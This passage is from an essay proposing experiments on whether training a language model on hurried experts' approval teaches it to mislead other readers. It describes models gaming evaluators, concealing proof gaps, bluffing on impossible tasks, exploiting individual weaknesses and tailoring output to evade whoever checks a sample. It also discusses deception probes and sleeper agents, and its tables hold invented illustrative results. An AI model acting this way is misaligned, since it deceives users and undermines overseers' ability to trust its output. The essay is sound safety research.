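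Suppose a system moves people's opinions by 12 points before it trains on mathematicians' approval and by 12.5 points afterwards. The trained system would comfortably outperform the elite debaters, but this training would account for only half a point of its effect.

The results for reward models give some reason to expect that training on mathematicians' verdicts would add little to a model's ability to persuade the public. Choosing replies by their predicted effect on the public added 2.32 points for the open models but only 0.63 for the commercial ones. A mathematician's verdict on a proof is a much less direct guide to what moves a voter, so training on it might add even less.

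However, the reward model only chose among replies that the persuading model had already written. Training that changes the persuading model could do more. In the 2025 experiments, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenAI's further training, so a developer's ordinary training can apparently make a model much more persuasive and less accurate. They couldn't observe the details of that training, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether rewards for approval caused the change.

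A system could also get better at winning approval without getting better at changing minds. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports that, in experiments, varying a chatbot's emotional language and personality changed people's trust in it but did not consistently change how much they donated. Training on mathematicians' approval might teach a system to seem impressive in a way that has little effect on what lay people believe or do.

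The effect of misleading claims must also be subtracted, because accuracy and persuasion can change separately. When Hackenburg and colleagues trained open models to imitate successful conversations, accuracy rose by 4.89 percentage points and persuasion barely changed. The effect of disposition must be subtracted too, but these experiments didn't measure it because the researchers told the models what to argue for.

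### Longer relationships and personal weaknesses

Short conversations about policy are a poor test of whether a system can exploit someone's weaknesses. In the 2025 experiments, the models received details such as people's political knowledge and trust in AI, but nothing systematic about their debts, addictions or fears. A small average effect can also hide a large effect on a few people. An average gain of 0.43 points could mean that everyone moved by 0.43, or that 2% of people moved by 21.5 and nobody else moved. Hackenburg and colleagues think people respond to political arguments in fairly similar ways, which favours the first possibility for politics, but the same may not hold for gambling or loneliness. The therapist chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues, for instance, caused harm by singling out a few vulnerable users.

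When researchers recontacted participants in the 2026 political experiments five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. Repeated conversations might sustain or strengthen these effects, but the experiments didn't test that. Participants were also talking to strangers, and people may respond differently to someone they know and trust.

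A chatbot that talks to the same person for months can learn what worries her, and she can come to rely on it. An earlier study summarised in *Tailored to you* found that people were more likely to see an AI as a friend when it had access to their previous chats, though this had no effect on their social and emotional health. In such a relationship, a model of the listener could matter much more than the number of facts per message. Writing proofs for a series of anonymous graders would give a system almost no practice at building such a model.

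## What experiments could tell the two views apart?

No one has yet directly tested what a system learns from mathematicians' approval. The nearest design is the Old Bailey experiment in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, which trained models as prosecutors and then counted their fabrications in two other roles. Each model had a fixed list of facts to draw on, so an auditor could count fabrications without arguing about tone, and a test with mathematicians should use such a list too. But the researchers trained every model to persuade, so their results can't show what a model learns from readers who are only supposed to check its work.

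Nobody has run the experiment proposed below, and the results given for it are invented to show how the arithmetic would work.

### Four versions of one model

Researchers would take a single language model and train four versions of it by reinforcement learning.

| Version | What earns the reward | Training material |
|---|---|---|
| A | A proof checker accepts the proof | Mathematics problems |
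| B | Mathematicians with three minutes approve the proof | The same mathematics problems |
| C | Lawyers with three minutes approve the answer | Questions about an invented tax code |
| D | Lay readers come to believe the claim | Harmless factual claims, half of them false |

A and B both write a proof in ordinary language, followed by a Lean version. A's reward depends only on the Lean code, and B's depends only on how readers judge the prose.

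C tests whether the effect is specific to mathematicians. If lay people accept more false claims from both B and C than from A, training a model to please any hurried expert may be enough to produce it. An invented tax code has answers that the researchers know for certain, and nobody can lose money by believing a wrong one. For comparison, D shows how persuasive this model could become if someone trained it to persuade.

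*Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) observes that arguments written by people tend to have a "smell", which gives experienced mathematicians a first impression well before they check individual steps. Authors with poor intuition usually leave enough superficial faults to arouse suspicion. B's judges get only three minutes so that they have little besides the smell to go on, which gives B every opportunity to learn to remove those faults. If hurried judges teach B nothing that works on other people, careful ones probably wouldn't either, although they might teach it subtler tricks.

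B would also need a reward model. *Proof-RM* (2026) describes one for written proofs, built from many kinds of questions and proofs. B's reward model would have to learn from the hurried mathematicians' verdicts, including their mistakes, because a reward model that judged proofs perfectly would make B the same as A.

All four versions should get the same amount of training, because the amount can change the result. *Best of n with misaligned reward models for math reasoning*, a forum post, reports that the correctness of a model's answers often rises and then falls as the experimenter optimizes harder for a flawed reward. B might therefore be better at math than the starting model after a short run but worse after a long one. The researchers should save copies at several points during training and test earlier copies as well as the last one.

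Researchers should also train each version more than once, because identical training runs can produce different models by chance. If repeating a run typically changes the share of false claims that readers accept by 3 percentage points, the difference between one run of each version will vary by about 4.2 points (3 × √2) even when the two kinds of training have the same effect. Adding readers doesn't reduce this variation, but averaging five runs of each version lowers it to 1.9 points.

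Repeated runs take a lot of computing time. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna and colleagues needed eight powerful graphics processors for about three days per run, even with a fairly small model, so twenty runs would occupy the same machine for about two months. They cite a tight budget as one reason for leaving out a further experiment.

### Testing on new readers

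The researchers would first check whether B learned to mislead mathematicians. They would show proofs with known errors to mathematicians who had supplied no training verdicts, and compare B's false positive rate with A's. If the two rates are the same, B has learned no persuasion that could transfer, and the experiment provides no evidence about either view.

The main test uses harmless questions with known answers, such as whether a helium balloon in a closed car moves forwards or backwards when the car speeds up. (It moves forwards, because the heavier air is pushed to the back.) The researchers tell all four versions which answer to defend, so the versions differ only in how they present the same claims. Half of the readers see an argument for the true answer and half see one for the false answer.

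Separate groups of mathematicians, other scientists such as biologists, and lay people would judge these arguments. Mathematicians are included, although there is no proof to check, to separate the effects of subject and audience. If B misled them about proofs but not about balloons, the change of subject would have stopped the transfer. If B misled them about balloons but failed to mislead lay people, the change of audience would have stopped it.

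How often readers accept true claims matters as much as how often they accept false ones, because both rates are needed to tell clarity from manipulation. In these invented results, readers accept 70% of A's true claims and 40% of its false ones.

| Possible result for B | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as A | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Clearer writing | 78% | 34% | 44 points |
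| More convincing whatever it defends | 76% | 46% | 30 points |
| Better only at defending errors | 70% | 46% | 24 points |

In the third of these results, readers accept more of everything, including falsehoods, and are no better at telling true from false than they were with A. A developer who measured only overall acceptance would be pleased with this result.

Wen and colleagues set a good example for the practical details. Their evaluators didn't know which version of the model had written an answer, never judged the same question twice, and reported how confident they were. The programming interface also stopped them from copying the code to ask ChatGPT about it, a precaution that matters more now than in 2024.

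Wen and colleagues hired 45 readers, gave them a trial round, and kept 35. They removed people with very low accuracy, particularly those who blindly agreed with the model. This screening makes sense in a study of competent evaluators, but it would be a mistake in a study of how well persuasion works on lay people, because it would remove the people who are easiest to mislead.

The test on lay readers also needs a comparison that involves no AI. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group information cards chosen to favour one outcome. Giving some lay readers similar cards on the balloon question would show how many people a one-sided selection of facts can mislead without skilful writing.

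### The transfer ratio

A single number can summarise how much of B's training carries over to a given audience:

transfer ratio = (B − A) / (D − A)

Each letter stands for the share of false claims that the audience accepts from that version. If lay people accept 40% from A, 45% from B and 65% from D, the ratio is

(45 − 40) / (65 − 40) = 0.2

Training on mathematicians would then have added a fifth as much ability to mislead lay people as direct training does. A ratio of 0 would mean that nothing carried over, and a negative ratio would mean that B's habits made it worse at misleading lay readers. The earlier toy calculation measured the share carried over differently, by comparing the gain with lay readers to the gain with mathematicians.

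The ratio can mislead when D barely improves on A. If lay people accept 40%, 42% and 43% of false claims from A, B and D, the ratio is 0.67, which looks like a lot of transfer even though B is only two percentage points above A. The researchers should always report the differences alongside the ratio.

A could also become a worse writer, since nothing in its reward depends on the prose. Wen and colleagues had this problem with the reading model they trained only on correctness. If lay people accept 45% of false claims from the starting model, 40% from A and 45% from B, the ratio is still 0.2, but only because A has become worse at persuading them, not because B has improved. Testing the starting model as well would reveal this and requires no extra training.

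### How many readers it would take

Small differences between versions need a lot of readers. To compare two acceptance rates p₁ and p₂, the usual formula for the number of independent judgements per version is

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The figure 7.85 reflects the conventional standards of a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of detecting one that does. It takes about 60 judgements per version to tell A's 40% from D's 65%, and about 1,530 to tell it from B's 45%.

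Even 1,530 judgements per version would give an imprecise estimate of the ratio. With the rates above, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.07 to 0.33. That would show some transfer, but not whether it was a fourteenth or a third of what direct training achieves.

The judgements also have to be independent, and several judgements from one person aren't, because trusting people tend to accept most claims and suspicious people tend to reject most. If each reader judges ten claims and the correlation between any two of a reader's judgements is 0.1, the researchers would need 1.9 times as many judgements, or about 2,900 per version from 290 people. That is still far cheaper than recruiting 1,530 people to judge one claim each.

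Lay readers are easy to recruit in such numbers. Mathematicians are harder to recruit, but the effect on them should be larger because B trained on them. If they accept 30% of false proofs from A and 50% from B, about 90 independent judgements per version would be enough to detect the difference. Other scientists would be the hardest group to test, because they are also scarce and might show only a small effect.

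### What a version does when nobody asks

The balloon test measures skill, because the researchers tell each version what to defend. To measure disposition, they would give each version an ordinary task that it can't complete and see whether it admits that it can't.

For instance, a version could use a list of five facts to answer a buyer's questions about a house. The buyer asks how old the roof is, which isn't on the list. The version's only instruction is to help the buyer. The researchers would count how often each version invents an age, avoids the question or says it doesn't know. Other tasks could involve a leaflet with a page missing or a bus connection that doesn't exist. The tasks should be new to every version, and none should involve mathematics.

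An invented answer may be an honest mistake, so the researchers would also ask the version afterwards whether its claim was true. The Old Bailey study did this with its prosecutors. In the trial of Francis Smith for killing Thomas Millwood in 1804, during a ghost scare in Hammersmith, the prosecutor claimed that nobody had reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing. An auditor marked this claim as a fabrication. The researchers then asked the model, with the evidence in view, whether the claim was an accurate fact about the case.

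Experimenters need to ask B a matching question about its own proofs, such as whether every step is justified. If B can identify gaps that its proofs gloss over, that counts as concealment. If it can't, its training may have made it confident instead of deceptive. Both kinds of system can do equal harm to a house buyer, but a developer would need a different remedy for each.

### Does it change tactics for a different reader?

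The balloon test can show that B misleads lay people, but not how. B might have learned a few habits that work on everybody, or it might figure out what will persuade a particular reader. The reader-change test tells these apart by keeping the claim fixed and changing the reader.

Suppose B has learned to mention respected names. The researchers ask it to defend the same false claim to someone who trusts experts and to someone known to distrust authority. If B has a fixed habit, it will mention the names to both readers. If it has an evaluator model, it should drop them for the sceptic and try something else, such as an everyday example.

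A pretrained model will already adapt to its reader to some extent, so the experiment has to compare how much B changes between readers with how much A does. Suppose A mentions two experts to the trusting reader and one to the sceptic. If B mentions six and five, it has learned to name more experts but adapts no more than A does. If B mentions six and one, it has learned to adapt much more to its reader.

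Even if B adapts its text to its readers, the change may not mislead them more effectively. To find out whether it does, the researchers would randomly assign real sceptics to read either the text written for sceptics or the text written for trusting readers, and do the same with trusting readers. If B has learned how the two groups differ, each group should be more easily misled by the text written for it.

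A label in the prompt could make this test too easy to pass, because B may have learned in training which tactic earned approval alongside that label. So the test should use only new descriptions, and the reader should reveal her distrust indirectly, for example by complaining that a famous professor once misled her.

The experiment should also control for the amount of text. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* repeated its analysis controlling for how many facts each persuader disclosed and how long the messages were. Without these controls, B could seem to read its audience well when it had only written more.

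B also has to be rewarded for adapting to the reader, which a reward model that knows nothing about the reader can't do. Half of B's training runs should therefore include a sentence about the referee, such as "she works in number theory and checks small cases", and use a reward model that takes this description into account. If only those runs produce a system that adapts, keeping graders anonymous could be an easy way for developers to guard against this.

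### Looking for deception inside the model

If researchers could detect deception in a model's internal activity, they wouldn't need thousands of readers. Wen and colleagues got discouraging results when they tried this with a probe, a small classifier applied to the numbers a model computes as it processes text.

They adapted a method that Anthropic researchers had published earlier in 2024. It starts by giving a model two short exchanges in which someone asks whether it is a helpful AI, one where it answers yes and one where it answers no. The difference between the model's internal activity in the two cases gives a direction, and the probe measures how far the activity behind a new answer points in that direction.

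The method had scored 99.3% AUROC on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs whenever a certain trigger appeared. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen bad output above a randomly chosen good one, so guessing scores 50%. Wen and colleagues' version did little better than guessing on the model they had trained for approval. They had improved the probe with a small neural network, tried many settings and reported the best result, so lack of effort doesn't explain the failure.

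One likely reason is that the two models differ in what they represent. The sleeper agent writes bad code when its trigger is present, so its internal activity has to distinguish prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. A model trained for approval may not represent that its program is wrong, in which case a probe has nothing to detect. Chandna and colleagues found cut-off problem descriptions in the same training setup, which makes this more plausible, because a model given only part of a problem could easily write a wrong program without representing the error.

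So in the four-version design, a probe tested only on planted deception can't rule out deception by B. The researchers would have to test the probe on B's own undetected errors, and separately on errors that B recognises when asked.

### Looking for a model of the reader

Researchers could also test whether B has an internal model of the evaluator. They would try to decode the reader's traits from B's internal activity, then alter that representation and see whether B's writing changes.

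Decoding a user's attributes from a model's internal activity is fairly easy by itself. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) does this for 13 attributes in three open models, and also compresses the activity into a shorter "user vector" with little loss of accuracy.

But decoding a reader's traits from a model's internal activity doesn't prove that the model has formed a view of that reader. In 2024, Chen and colleagues trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal activity of Llama-2-Chat-13B, and took the probes' success as evidence that the model builds an internal picture of the user. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares those probes with a simple classifier that uses no language model and only counts words and letter sequences in the conversation.

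| Attribute | Probe of the model's activity | Wording alone |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The wording of the conversations reveals nearly everything about the user attribute being probed. If a user mentions her grandchildren, a word counter can guess that she is old. A probe can do the same, because the model's activity carries information about the words it has just read. *How High Is 0.6?* concludes that the published accuracies can't establish that the model has a user model, but leaves open whether it has one. It says that finding out would require conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

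Such conversations are possible for the trait that matters here. An experimenter could show the model four short proofs, two of which cite a famous mathematician, and a separate list of one reader's verdicts on them. A trusting reader accepts the two proofs with famous names and rejects the others, and a sceptic does the opposite. Both lists contain two acceptances and two rejections, and the order of the proofs changes every time. Counting words therefore can't distinguish the two readers, so the model has to match verdicts to proofs to learn whether a reader trusts authority.

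If a probe can still decode her trust from B, and does so better than from A, B represents something about how readers judge. B might not use that information when it writes, so the next step is to change the representation and see whether the output changes.

One way is to take B's average internal activity when it writes for sceptics and subtract its average when it writes for trusting readers. Adding the difference while B writes for a trusting reader should make it write as if for a sceptic, with fewer famous names. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* builds its interventions this way and compares them with random changes over the same range of strengths. The comparison is essential because any large enough disturbance will change what a model writes.

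Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, used a more precise intervention to study why models give in to persuasion. They gave a model a factual question with a misleading passage, then replaced the output of one internal component with its output from a run with a neutral sentence instead of the passage. Most components made almost no difference, but a few attention heads, which move information from one part of a text to another, restored much of the model's support for the right answer. Researchers could use the same swap on B, copying one component's output from a run with a sceptical reader into a run with a trusting one to see whether the famous names disappear.

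They could also search for whatever training changed, without guessing in advance. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found their "toxic persona" this way. They compared 2.1 million internal features of GPT-4o before and after training on wrong answers, and picked out 1,000 whose activity had increased. They then strengthened each one in the original model and kept the ten that controlled misbehaviour most strongly. Weakening those ten in the misaligned models suppressed the misbehaviour. They limited the strength of both interventions so that no more than a tenth of the answers became incoherent.

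Running the same search on A and B would give the most direct evidence about transfer. Suppose researchers find a feature that is more active in B than in A, and weakening it makes B's bad proofs easier to catch. If the general view is right, weakening it should also make B's arguments about balloons less misleading. If the narrow view is right, the feature should matter only for proofs, perhaps because it represents something like "a well-known lemma".

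A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to read models' preferences, then tried to change the models' choices by pushing their activity in the direction the probes found. This swung the choices of Gemma-3-27B by 0.94 on the paper's scale. With a much larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe was more accurate, but the swing was only 0.06. The pilot covered only ten pairs of options, and the larger model sends different inputs through different parts of its network, which is known to weaken this kind of intervention. A representation could therefore matter to B's writing even if the first attempt to alter it has no effect.

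### What each view predicts

Neither view covers the possibility that B picks up habits that mislead everyone without having any model of its readers. The middle column of the table is for that case.

| Test | Narrow view | General habits, no reader model | General view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do new mathematicians accept more false proofs from B than from A? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do mathematicians accept more false claims from B outside mathematics? | No | Yes | Yes |
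| Do other scientists? | Slightly at most | Yes | Yes |
| Do lay people? | No, ratio near 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Does C mislead lay people as much as B does? | Possibly more, as its prose is closer to theirs | About as much | About as much |
| Does B hide failures outside mathematics more than A does? | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Does B adapt to a sceptical reader more than A does? | No | No | Yes |
| Does altering the reader's represented traits change B's writing more than A's? | No | No | Yes |

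Success with lay people counts against the narrow view, but it can't distinguish general habits from a general evaluator model, as the reader-change and internal tests can. The distinction matters to developers because they can find a fixed habit by reading a sample of outputs and then penalise it, whereas a system that adapts to its reader might behave differently for whoever checks the sample.

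Some results would fit none of the columns. If B hid failures in the house-buying task but was no better than A at defending false claims about balloons, its disposition to mislead would have transferred without its skill at persuasion. The evidence about bluffing on failed tasks makes this outcome realistic, and a study that measured only persuasion would miss it.

### Simulated mathematicians with planted weaknesses

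Researchers could rehearse the whole experiment with language models in place of people. Liu and colleagues show how to build such simulated readers, giving each character a hidden profile that includes one of four kinds of resistance and a level of trust in the persuader's ability, goodwill and integrity. Detailed rules determine how the profile affects the character's behaviour. For example, a character becomes permanently resistant to a tactic after hearing it more than twice without progress.

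Researchers could instead plant a weakness in each of several simulated mathematicians. One might accept any step that cites a named lemma, another might test only small cases, and a third might stop reading closely after two pages. Because the researchers would know each weakness in advance, they could measure how quickly B found it.

Without planted weaknesses, the simulated readers might be too good at spotting errors. *MathCoPilot* (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 polished but deliberately flawed proofs of two theorems about differential equations, and both models rejected both proofs. That is only four verdicts, but a strong model asked to look for errors may not behave much like a mathematician who has only three minutes.

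By planting the weaknesses, the researchers could build in the result. If a simulated mathematician trusts named lemmas and a simulated patient trusts named doctors, a habit of citing names will transfer between them by design. The researchers should therefore include patients with a different weakness, such as impatience with long explanations. A fixed habit of citing names would fail with those patients, but a system that works out each reader's weakness from her replies could still succeed.

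Simulations also leave open whether models and people give in for the same reasons. Sun and colleagues traced the effect of misleading passages to particular keywords. These keywords shifted a few attention heads to a different answer option, which the heads then copied. Nobody knows whether anything similar happens in human readers. Simulated mathematicians are useful for finding faults in the experiment's design and estimating how many readers it needs, but answering the question requires testing human readers.

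### A system that has never read human text

If B models its readers, its knowledge of them could come from the mathematicians or from pretraining. Wang and colleagues suspected pretraining in their own case, because a numerical reward alone was enough to produce broad misconduct. They suggest that training may have used something the model already represented.

A system trained only on formal mathematics would help to separate the two sources, because it would have learned nothing about people until mathematicians began to judge its work. But it couldn't write English, so nobody could test whether it had learned to defend claims outside mathematics.

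Researchers could get round this by writing ten short statements on cards for each question, all true but some misleading when read alone, and letting the system choose five and put them in order. It would have to receive the question and the statements in coded form, with labels such as "supports the claim", "names an expert" and "long". The system would be trained to choose cards about mathematical claims for hurried mathematicians, then tested on choosing cards about other subjects for lay people. A pretrained version could do the same task for comparison.

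If only the pretrained version learned to mislead lay people, pretraining would be the important factor, and systems built from proof libraries alone would be safer in this respect. If both versions learned it, a system could learn something general about readers from mathematicians' verdicts alone. However, the cards measure a narrow skill, because a system that is poor at choosing among ten statements could still be very good at writing its own.

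### Consent and debriefing

Participants should consent beforehand to being persuaded of false claims. Researchers can tell them that some of the arguments are misleading without saying which ones. This warning will probably make participants more suspicious and lower acceptance rates in all four versions. The effect should be similar across versions, so comparisons between them remain useful, but acceptance rates outside the laboratory could be higher.

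Afterwards, participants need to learn the truth and take it in. Akbulut and colleagues ended their sessions with a video, a written explanation and a required quiz. A researcher could also ask participants about the balloon again a week later, and should give a better explanation to anyone who still answers incorrectly.

The mathematicians whose verdicts train B should also be told, before they start, that the experiment depends on a system learning their weaknesses. Nobody should publish verdicts under their names. Version D raises a different concern because it is built to persuade people of falsehoods. The researchers can release their results and test questions without releasing the model.

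### What a null result would leave open

If B misleads mathematicians but lay people accept 40% of false claims from both A and B, the result would support the narrow view for this model, this amount of training and short written arguments.

A null result would not rule out a small effect. Detecting a rise from 40% to 42% takes about 9,500 independent judgements per version, more than six times as many as the design includes. A rise of two percentage points would still matter in a system that talks to millions of people, because it would mislead many more of them. The researchers should decide before they begin how small an effect they are willing to ignore.

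The starting model might also be so persuasive already that no training could add much. Comparing D with A checks for this. If D misleads lay people no more often than A does, the test could not have shown transfer, so B's failure to improve is not evidence against it. If D improves by 25 points and B by none, the null result is far more convincing.

Transfer might depend on model size. A small model may need all its capacity to learn which lemmas reassure a number theorist, while a larger one could learn the general rule about readers that explains why those lemmas work. Repeating the experiment with three or four sizes from the same model family would show whether the transfer ratio grows with size. A ratio of zero at every size would be much better evidence against transfer than zero at one size, especially if D kept improving as the models grew.

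A null result on persuasion would also be weak evidence about people who talk to the same assistant every day for a year, because an experiment that lasts an afternoon can't reproduce that kind of relationship.
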